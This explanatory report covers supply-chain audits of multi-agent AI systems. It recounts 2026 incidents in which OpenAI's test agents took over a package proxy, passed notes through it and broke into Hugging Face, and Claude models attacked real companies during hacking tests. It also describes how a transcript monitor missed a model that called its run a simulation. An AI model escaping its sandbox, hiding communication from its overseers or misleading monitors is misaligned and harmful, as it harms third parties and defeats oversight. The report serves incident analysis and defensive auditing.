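# Supply-chain audits of multi-agent AI systems: checking whether components can be compromised in the same way

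## What is a shared compromise path, and what does an audit for one look for?

A supply-chain audit of a multi-agent AI system checks the parts that a group of cooperating AI agents relies on. These include the language models and the tools, software packages, written instructions, passwords and isolated machines around them, many of which come from outside suppliers. Organisations usually carry out such an audit after an attacker, or one of their own agents, has got through one part of the system. They then need to find out whether the same route would work elsewhere. If it would, it is a shared compromise path.

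*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a foundation language model that takes in information from its environment, keeps state between turns, plans sequences of actions, and acts through tools or messages to other agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines a system as multi-agent when at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. Two agents that run on the same model still count as two participants.

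### An office with three agents

A small firm might use three agents to reimburse its staff's expenses. An intake agent reads emailed claims, a checking agent compares each claim with the firm's rules and ledger, and a payment agent sends the money. The table lists what else the system needs, with one component per row. A component is anything an agent system relies on, so an outside test environment would also count.

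| Component | What it is | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | A server that passes agents' requests to a language model and returns the answers | All three agents use one gateway |
| Tool server | A program that offers tools to agents, most often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting the two | One for mail, from a supplier; one for the ledger, which the firm wrote itself; one for payments |
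| Skill | A package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task | A receipt-reading skill from a public registry |
| Package proxy | An internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that isolated machines need not reach the internet | Supplies the sandbox |
| Credential | A password, key or token that proves a right to do something | The payment agent holds a token for the bank account |
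| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment in which an agent runs | The checking agent runs scripts on spreadsheets there |

An auditor can draw this office as a directed graph whose nodes are the agents and components. An edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can influence the second, either because the first has permission to or because the second trusts what it sends. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses nearly the same kind of graph, in which an edge (*s*₁, *s*₂) means that source *s*₁ may access or influence source *s*₂. For example, a user has an edge to her own calendar but not to her colleague's.

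A compromise path is a sequence of nodes *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ. The first is an entry point that an attacker can reach, the last is something worth protecting, and each edge between them is a step made possible by some flaw, permission or trust relation. In the office, one such path runs from an outside sender to the intake agent, the checking agent, the payment agent and finally the bank account. No single part of the path has to be faulty. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile content passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches a privileged tool. Even if each hand-over is valid by itself, the whole path can be unsafe if a summary along the way drops the record of where a claim came from.

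The kind of edge matters too. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes who can deliver a message to whom, who can authorise an action, and who can request it. Its example is also a reimbursement, in which a relay can forward a claim that someone approved a payment but has no right to sign the approval or trigger the payment. If the payment agent pays because the checking agent tells it a manager has agreed, a false message is enough to trigger a payment. If the payment tool server checks the manager's signature itself, a false message alone is not enough. An auditor who drew only the message edges would see no difference between the two designs.

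### Three ways of sharing a path

A compromise path is shared when the path, or a single step of it, works against more than one component or agent. This can happen in three ways, and a check that works for one can miss the others.

Several agents may use the same component instance. All three office agents call one model gateway, so an intruder who controls it can read their requests and alter the answers they get. Yang and colleagues treat control of shared infrastructure, such as a router or a common store of state, as a separate starting position for an attacker. To check for this, an auditor lists every agent connected to the gateway and what each one can do. The agents' abilities are easy to leave out, but they matter because an intruder who reaches the intake agent can read mail, while one who reaches the payment agent can move money.

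Separate components may also repeat the same flaw. For example, the mail tool server might open any file an agent names without checking that it is in a permitted folder, and the ledger tool server might do the same. Different people wrote the two programs and neither depends on the other, so tracing connections from the mail server won't reveal the flaw in the ledger server, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. To find both, an auditor has to describe the mistake in general terms and look for it in each tool server.

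In other cases, components share no flaw but depend on the same supplier or the same untested assumption. If one small company publishes the receipt-reading skill and also maintains a package in the proxy's store, whoever takes over that company's publishing account can change both. To find this, the auditor has to check who can release new versions of each component. Shared assumptions are harder to find. The firm may regard its sandbox as sealed because it can reach only the package proxy, and regard the proxy as safe because only a sealed sandbox connects to it. But the proxy does reach the internet, and nobody has tested whether a program in the sandbox could get out through it. The auditor has to test the two together, because both may work as designed, and reviewing either one's code against its design would then find nothing wrong.

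A shared model can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues note that common models, prompts or sources of evidence can make agents behave alike, so their agreement overstates the evidence. If the checking and payment agents run on the same model, a doctored receipt that fools the first may well fool the second, so the second approval adds little assurance that the receipt is genuine. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault or condition that makes several components fail together.

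### Vulnerable, compromised, exploited

People often confuse "vulnerable", "compromised" and "exploited" after an incident. A vulnerable component has a flaw that someone could use. A compromised component is one that someone controls or has altered without authorization. An exploited flaw is one that someone has used.

A component can be compromised without containing any programming mistake. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a 2022 attack in which attackers uploaded a malicious package to the public Python registry under a name that imitated a part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The package stole data from the machines of people who installed it. A search for coding errors could have missed it, because the code did what its makers intended. Conversely, a vulnerable component may never be harmed. The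 flaw may lie in a function that the system never calls. Whether the flaw can be triggered in the way the system uses the component is called reachability. An attacker may also exploit a flaw once, copy data and leave every program unaltered, in which case a later inspection of the programs will find the vulnerability but no trace of the theft.

A post-incident audit therefore has three activities:

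- **Exposure tracing** asks which agents and systems depend on a component known to be flawed or malicious. It follows the edges of the graph outward from that component, with the help, where one exists, of a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a system's components with their versions and origins.
- **Variant search** asks which other components contain a flaw with the same root cause.
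- **Retrospective review** asks whether the same failure had already happened. Its material is logs and transcripts, a transcript being the record of one agent run with its prompts, reasoning, actions and results.

Exposure tracing suits the office's shared gateway, and variant search suits its two carelessly built tool servers. Neither suits the common supplier or the untested assumption about the sandbox as well. Tracing can find the supplier if the records list it. Inventories don't record assumptions, however, and a variant search finds this one only if the auditor has described the original failure broadly enough. Retrospective review is the most direct way to check whether anyone has exploited a flaw.

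An audit's coverage and sensitivity limit what it can find. Coverage is the share of relevant components or runs that the audit examines, and sensitivity is the chance that it flags a real case among them. An audit that covers 80% of transcripts and flags half of the real cases in them will find about 40% of all cases, if cases are about as common in the other 20%.

### Where the practice comes from

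From December 2021 onwards, all three activities took place under great pressure. Log4j is a free logging program that Java developers have built into thousands of other packages. On 24 November, an engineer at Alibaba reported a flaw in it, now called Log4Shell, that let an outsider run code on the affected machine. The flaw became public on 9 December, a day before the official repair. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes what followed in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Log4j had no customer list, and its volunteer maintainers did not know who used it. It often sat several layers deep inside other products, where common scanners had trouble detecting it. Companies had to work out for themselves where they ran it, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. In *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*, ISACA, an association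 of IT auditors, reports that the flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of the largest public repository.

While firms traced their exposure, researchers examined the rest of Log4j and reported four more vulnerabilities by 28 December. Three of these allowed an attacker to run code, so firms that had just installed one repair had to install others. The first known exploitation began on 1 December, and the company that observed it thought it consistent with someone testing the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration. The Board found no further evidence of exploitation before the flaw became public. It concluded that exploitation afterwards was lower than many experts had predicted, but this was difficult to establish because there was almost no count of how many of the enormous number of vulnerable systems had been exploited. Many organisations collected no data on exploitation,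 and defenders struggled to tell researchers' scans from attacks.

The nuclear industry formalized such searches well before this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes two kinds in its *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022). Extent of condition is how far the actual fault exists in other equipment, processes or human performance. Extent of cause is the potential for its root cause to exist there. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), a procedure for inspectors, gives an example. If a valve actuator fails because its motor has too little torque, the inspectors sample other valve actuators. If the torque was too low because an engineering design guide was inadequate, they review other design guides, including ones that have nothing to do with valves. The procedure also calls for reviewing earlier occurrences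 and, where there are several problems, looking for shared causes in equipment, procedures or staff.

Variant search in software can follow either line, and how far it goes depends on what the auditor calls the root cause. In the office, if the auditor decides the root cause is that the mail server does not check file names, the search extends to the other tool servers. If the auditor decides it is that nobody reviews a tool server before it goes live, the search extends to everything the firm put into service without review. The NRC's list of common errors in root-cause analysis includes setting too narrow a scope, mistaking an intermediate cause for the root, and naming a cause that only restates the effect. Any of these would shrink the search without anyone noticing.

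The cause is not always known when the search begins. EFCOG's *Extent of Condition Evaluations* (2006), a white paper by contractors to the US Department of Energy, notes that in many situations causal analysis has to wait until the extent of the condition is clear. A bad procedure for one unusual task calls for a narrow review, but a bad procedure for changing air filters calls for a broad one if many buildings use such filters. Sometimes auditors can tell which review is needed only after a preliminary look. The white paper recommends going back and forth between cause and extent, and warns against a "checklist mentality".

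### What agents add

Owners of AI systems face much the same difficulty as Log4j users did. In a survey of participants at a workshop held by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations responded, so this is weak evidence at best. With agents, even a complete list of installed software would leave out parts of the supply chain.

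An agent may fetch a skill, connect to a tool server or read a web page in the middle of a task, and may use different ones in the next run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, point out that risks can enter through retrieved documents, tool outputs, stored memories and messages from other agents, none of which appears in a static inventory. They propose a graph that links the fixed components to the goals, reasoning and actions of each run, so that an auditor can trace a suspicious event back to its source and then forward to its effects. They used the graph to recover the attack chain in four staged scenarios, which shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

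Text can also compromise an agent, just as code can. Chu describes a malicious tool server whose tool descriptions, which an agent reads to learn what the tools do, contain hidden instructions to send out private data. A document that an agent retrieves in a routine search can also corrupt its long-term memory and change what it does in an unrelated session weeks later. In a variant search, the suspect "code" may therefore be an ordinary sentence, which an attacker can reword without limit. System logs are also weak evidence for retrospective review. In an example from Li and colleagues, the log records the same file deletion whether a user asked for it or a poisoned document induced it, and reviewers can tell the two apart only from the agent's context and reasoning.

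The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warns in *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?* that a single compromised interaction can spread across systems when agents hold lasting credentials or broad access to other services. An exposure trace that covers only the office's own programs would miss whatever the payment agent's token gives access to at the bank.

Agents can also look for routes themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. An auditor who pictures an outside attacker maps the connections that attacker would be likely to find and use. But an agent inside a sandbox can try every connection open to it, including ones nobody thought of as a way out, and if a repair closes one, it can try the next.

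## Why did repairing one flaw not close the shared package server to OpenAI's agents?

Early in July 2026, OpenAI repaired a package proxy that its own agents had taken over. Two days later, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt proxy, and from there they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI was reporting on its own failure, but it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

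### One server for many sandboxes

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, where agents often need to install software. It ran a package proxy, its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, so that sandboxes would not each have to contact public package registries directly. OpenAI expected this to reduce contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. Some training or test runs could also read web content through a second controlled service. The security tests that led to the incident had only the package proxy, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it disclosed the incident on 21 July.

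Agents needed a credential to fetch packages from Artifactory, and OpenAI gave many workloads the same one. Sharing a credential saves engineers from issuing a new one to each short-lived sandbox, though OpenAI does not give that as its reason. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, but agents wrote files with it, and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes it as an upload credential. An auditor who trusted the "reader" label would have recorded that files could move from Artifactory to each sandbox, but not that they could move back. Because they could move both ways, anything one agent wrote to Artifactory could reach every other agent that looked there, even though the network kept their sandboxes apart.

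Agents discovered by accident that they could use Artifactory as a message board without exploiting a software flaw. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own.

An agent in any sandbox could therefore get out if it could make the proxy forward requests to addresses that OpenAI had not approved. An agent that learned how to do this could tell the others.

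### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, an agent that could not download files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch an outside address for it. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, partly with information from the message board. Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery, because the server sends a request that an outsider has chosen. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

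On 26 June, agents took full control of the proxy. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An old function for renewing access tokens accepted a token with an invalid signature and returned a valid one with administrator rights. The agents created administrator accounts for themselves and installed plugins (scripts that extend Artifactory) to run commands on the server.

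The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

The agents' activity continued for another week, until their heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Responders did not find the unauthorized accounts and plugins until 5 July. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI put a rebuilt server into service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions the agents had exploited, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. It reported the token flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its security tests on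 7 July.

OpenAI writes that the people who led the response in July did not realize that a message board existed or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June and another team had seen it in May. A search of the company's alerts and tickets would have shown them that the outage was the third sign of the same problem. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

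### From the proxy to Hugging Face

Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server went into service. They used what OpenAI describes as a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory. That afternoon they set up a new message board, using folder names to carry the messages. The first board had consisted of files.

On 9 July, one agent gained control of the virtual machine that ran its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but they did not cover Artifactory, a server that OpenAI had allowed to make its own connections, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

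The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets built to exploit Hugging Face's servers. Processing these datasets made the servers disclose secrets and later run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of first running code on a server, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

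The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private source repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026). The company found that the agents had accessed five datasets connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, but had not touched its models, its users' datasets or the software it distributes.

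Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July.

### What the early-July repairs covered

OpenAI's researchers said at the Black Hat security conference in August that when the company resumed work, it believed it had fixed the problem (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The table compares each repair with what the agents did afterwards.

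| What agents had used | What OpenAI did on 5 and 6 July | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| The token-renewal flaw | Blocked the function | Became administrators again on 13 July, through a flaw in the handling of Ruby packages |
| The shared credential | Removed it from new workloads | Obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, on 9 July |
| A message board made of files | Took the server offline and started a rebuilt one | Made a board out of folder names on 8 July |
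| Requests to outside addresses | Restricted the kinds of request allowed | Failed in three attempts on 6 July, then succeeded on 8 July through another flaw |

The repairs seem to have blocked the paths they targeted. The agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses produced errors, so a tester who replayed the known attack on 6 July would probably have concluded that the proxy was safe. But untrusted agents could still send requests to the proxy, and the proxy could still contact the internet, so any further flaw in how it handled requests might let the agents reach the internet too.

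The nuclear regulator distinguishes the extent of a fault from the extent of its cause. Under that distinction, how much OpenAI had to fix depends on what it took the cause to be. Blocking one function was enough if the cause was a faulty signature check. But if the cause was the assumption that agents could not use a package proxy to get out, OpenAI also had to check every other function that fetches something from outside, and the second service through which some workloads read the web. OpenAI's report describes no such search before the tests resumed.

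A search in those two days would probably have missed some flaws anyway, since JFrog kept publishing new ones in Artifactory until late August. Cutting the proxy off from the internet, or leaving the tests switched off, would have been more reliable, because neither depends on finding every flaw. OpenAI did both on 19 and 20 July. It stopped ExploitGym, at first denied all outgoing connections from the research sandboxes, and blocked their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. The disruption was considerable, because many workloads needed packages. On 6 July the company had evidence that an internal server was compromised but none of an attack on anyone else, which makes its less disruptive choice then easier to understand.

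The agents also still had a reason to look for a way out. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. While the first board and the route to the internet were open, OpenAI had also trained the internal research model behind most of the intrusion. In some training tasks, the model earned rewards after probing its surroundings for tools it was not meant to use. Training also reinforced a rarer habit of passing notes between agents through shared systems, which OpenAI thinks probably made Artifactory a more obvious choice for a message board. Rebuilding the server removed the messages but did not change what the model had learned in training.

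Stolen keys can also keep working after a repair. When agents became administrators on 13 July, they copied the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. Material from that theft remained in a part of the proxy's store that anyone on the system could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found it and used it to make a new administrator token. Because they did not have to repeat the original attack, fixing the flaw behind it would not have stopped them unless OpenAI had also replaced the key.

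### How many flaws were there?

OpenAI and JFrog at first seemed to disagree about the number of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI described one on 21 July, while JFrog's post of 27 July described several. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted the mismatch and added that neither company had matched any published vulnerability record to the incident.

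OpenAI and JFrog appear to have been counting different things. OpenAI meant the flaw that agents used to reach the internet in July. In a 28 July update, it said its models had found other Artifactory flaws during the review and that it had reported those too. JFrog referred to flaws in the plural, which seems to cover everything reported to it.

OpenAI's technical report describes at least five Artifactory flaws that agents exploited. They are the forwarded requests in May, the token renewal in June, the new way out in July, the handling of Ruby packages, and a fault that let an agent store its own container image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI gives a public record number only for the last, CVE-2026-66384. The June flaw closely matches CVE-2026-65616 in JFrog's security advisories.

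Published counts also differ because some go by software release and others by date. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists nine numbered flaws as repaired in version 7.161.15, released on 27 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counts eight that JFrog credits to OpenAI staff, and noze attributes the ninth to a researcher at Oligo Security.

| Count | What it includes |
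|---|---|
| 1 | The flaw OpenAI named in July as the agents' way to the internet |
| At least 5 | Artifactory flaws that agents exploited from May to July, going by OpenAI's descriptions |
| 8 | Flaws repaired in the 27 July release and credited to OpenAI staff |
| 9 | All numbered flaws repaired in that release |
| 13 | All Artifactory flaws JFrog published on 27 July, four of which it had repaired in earlier versions |
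| 43 | All Artifactory flaws JFrog published from 27 July to 28 August |

JFrog warns in its release notes that several of the flaws could together allow a critical attack on Artifactory servers that admit anonymous users, a setting that is off by default. Another company running Artifactory would not have checked for this combination if it had looked only for a single zero-day.

### What the wider search found

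JFrog repaired its cloud service itself, but customers who ran their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install each new version. The company published 25 more flaws on 12 August and four on 25 August. An OpenAI researcher found at least one of the August flaws, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026). JFrog's list had gained only nine entries for Artifactory from January 2024 until the day before the July release. The jump to 43 in under five weeks more likely reflects how hard people were looking than a sudden decline in the software's quality.

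At least six of the 43 flaws are variants of one mistake, in which Artifactory could send requests to addresses it should have refused. JFrog published four of these on 27 July, including flaws in how Artifactory handled Terraform, Cargo and Ansible packages. It published two more on 25 August, in the code for CocoaPods packages and for downloads from version-control systems. An auditor who had tested one package format would have learned little about the others, even within a single product.

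The most serious flaw of the series came three days later, so a customer who had installed every repair up to 25 August was still exposed. Under Artifactory's default configuration, the flaw could give administrator's rights to someone with network access but no login. The security firm watchTowr reported attacks using it by 1 September, according to SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*. The US government's cybersecurity agency added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the next day, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records.

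In an update on 5 August, JFrog wrote that OpenAI had a "fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". JFrog does not date that event. If the event was the July outage, the claim can be true only of flaws known at the time, because agents used a flaw that was still unknown on 8 July.

Since 5 September, new versions of JFrog's Artifactory have also blocked remote plugin installation unless the owner turns it on. Agents had used plugins to run commands after taking over the server in June. The new default makes that step harder for any intruder who becomes an administrator, whichever flaw they used, but plugins already on a server keep working.

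OpenAI meanwhile had to find out where else its agents had been. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These matches connected the two incidents.

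By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that agents had accessed during the incident, and a few more from other tests. The agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also took control of a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal, which said its own platform remained intact.

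The search inside OpenAI also showed that agents had read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI confirmed that an agent had replaced a trusted container image in the proxy's store with its own, but found no evidence that any other workload had run the replacement.

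Staff also had trouble tracing the models themselves. On 23 July, they reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family. Six days later, they found another version still running, with little traffic.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's plan of action covers containment, monitoring, model training and incident response. For containment, the company is moving untrusted code into virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and an independent one around the cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that a sandbox can reach, so that none offers an easier way around the boundary. This last measure addresses the assumption that the July repairs did not, and it applies to services other than Artifactory.

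OpenAI is expanding the automatic review of its agents' reasoning and actions. By its own estimate, made with hindsight, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. A tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, but people decided to let the run continue. Under stricter new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company has also searched past training runs for similar behaviour, and other developers have begun their own reviews.

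The plan also includes regular automated tests in which OpenAI's models attack its research environments to check that the security boundaries hold. The tests are meant to cover supporting services and their configuration as well as individual programs. OpenAI has begun with its existing security teams and is still working towards continuous tests run by agents. Such a test could have been useful on 6 July, because an agent told to get out of the sandbox by any route would have kept looking for other flaws besides the one already repaired.

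How much a passed test would prove depends on the effort put into it. JFrog says the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. A routine test using a small fraction of that time might find no way through a proxy that agents would get through in a long evaluation.

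## How did AI developers search past test runs for the same failure, and what did they miss?

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, which gave other developers reason to check whether their own models had done something similar unnoticed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started checking two days later. It found three incidents within a day but missed a fourth, and then searched several thousand times as many transcripts. Its findings drew attention to a testing company whose environments OpenAI, Meta and Google had also used.

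### The first search

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into another machine on a private network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic runs them without the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, to learn what the model itself can do. This is safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's machines.

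Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the search. On 23 July, the company began checking old transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found possible cases that day and stopped all its cyber tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, which had supplied the environments, and contacted the organisations whose systems Claude had entered. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

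The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained an intrusion.

Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

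In another run, Claude Mythos 5 came across a fictional firm's setup instructions for staff, which included installing a Python package that did not exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public Python registry, where it stayed for less than an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that automatically scan new packages. One system leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter its owner's database.

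In the sixth run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

All the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, and none limited where it could look for the flag. Anthropic had not noticed the intrusions earlier because it checked few test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Small samples often miss rare events. A 5% sample, for instance, would have had about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the six runs.

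### The transcripts that were not on the list

In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently, Anthropic found a set of runs that also had internet access but that its July search had missed. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it failed to abort its task. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the problem was older than it had thought.

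Anthropic explained the mistake in an assessment it published in September. It had relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In such a search, an AI agent chooses where to look and which records to open, as a human investigator would. This is quick, but if the agent overlooks a place where records are stored, its results will not show the gap. The figure of 141,006 was the number of relevant runs that Anthropic knew about, not a complete count.

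The July search therefore seems to have missed the January run because that run was not among the 141,006 transcripts searched. Nobody had examined the run and wrongly judged it harmless, and reading those transcripts more carefully would not have found it.

The failure itself also made the list hard to draw up. Anthropic wanted to examine the runs that could have reached the internet, but neither it nor Irregular had known which ones could. An auditor who selected runs by their prompts or intended settings would have missed the relevant runs, because their prompts and settings indicated no internet access. The auditor has to check what happened during each run, such as which addresses the model contacted.

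### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's next search did this across about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. They also included reinforcement learning runs, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and the logs of agents that other agents had started.

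Anthropic first scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Models often write or read web addresses without visiting them, so Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This design addresses the July problem because nobody has to know in advance which environments were open. It loses some sensitivity, though, because a real case has to pass both stages. If each stage catches 90% of the real cases that reach it, the two together catch 81%. The first stage could miss a run in which the model reached an outside system through an internal server and no public address appeared in the transcript. The second depends on Claude recognising an intrusion in a transcript.

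The scan found the four known incidents again, which shows that it can detect similar cases. This is weaker evidence that it can detect other kinds, particularly because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it set up the search.

Another Anthropic test shows how an AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning of the model it checks. Anthropic tested a monitor on the three incidents from July. The monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, is used to check transcripts after the fact and is separate from the system that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, probably too few for anyone to have noticed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

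Removing the reasoning from transcripts would not always help. The monitor flagged the research model's run, but it would probably have missed the problem if the model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm, because it was hard to tell from the actions alone that anyone had been harmed. An auditor would do better to review each transcript twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without.

### Anthropic's own sandboxes

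The four incidents all took place in environments that another company had built, but Anthropic also checked its own. It ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models, including hacking tests, and reported the results on 31 August. The monitors looked for misconfigured sandboxes and for models that had exploited a flaw to escape a sandbox.

In tests that used its standard sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach something outside that it was not supposed to. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system. Anthropic said it was fixing the misconfigurations. It also moved its high-risk cyber tests into sandboxes with stronger isolation.

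The misconfigurations matter even though nobody outside was harmed. OpenAI's agents had misused the package proxy for about two months before they broke into Hugging Face. A review that counts only intrusions would miss such early signs. Anthropic's check did record them, but it covered only recent tests in its own sandboxes, so it could not show whether outside partners' environments had similar faults.

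### The test environments from Irregular

Irregular is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. It builds simulated company networks and has a new model attack them thousands of times, often within two or three days, to see how dangerous the model would be if malicious people used it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one test, in which the model plays a malicious employee of a medium-sized company who wants data from a production database. Irregular made up the company's name, and its usual check for real companies or websites using that name missed a little-known domain. Although the instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network, models targeted the real domain in a handful of runs. The site lacked several common protections, and the models found it easy to break into.

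Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. They were hard to spot because the models were supposed to be hacking, which sets off ordinary security alarms throughout a normal test. An intrusion differed from a proper run mainly in who owned the machine under attack, and a monitor can check that only if it has a list of permitted targets.

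A model could do harm only if its environment was open to the internet and it had some reason to go there. The shared name was one such reason, and in Anthropic's other incidents a missing Python package and an unreachable target had the same effect. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of the attacks, whereas changing the company's name would have prevented only those on its namesake.

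It is less clear how the connection came to be open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. It now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test with its customers. Someone may have chosen a wrong setting, or the companies may have disagreed about what the right setting was without realizing it. An auditor would want to know which happened in order to decide whether to check other machines for wrong settings or other agreements for misunderstandings. According to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has since cut off internet access in its tests until it has a new way of containing the models.

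### OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI learned of this further incident because its disclosure of the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 4 August. One of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, apparently through a basic security flaw, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. The model had been told that it had no internet access. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation to assess the extent of the damage. That investigation was still under way and had found no effects beyond the site's own data. OpenAI promised to review how it arranges outside tests, but it did not report searching past transcripts as Anthropic had.

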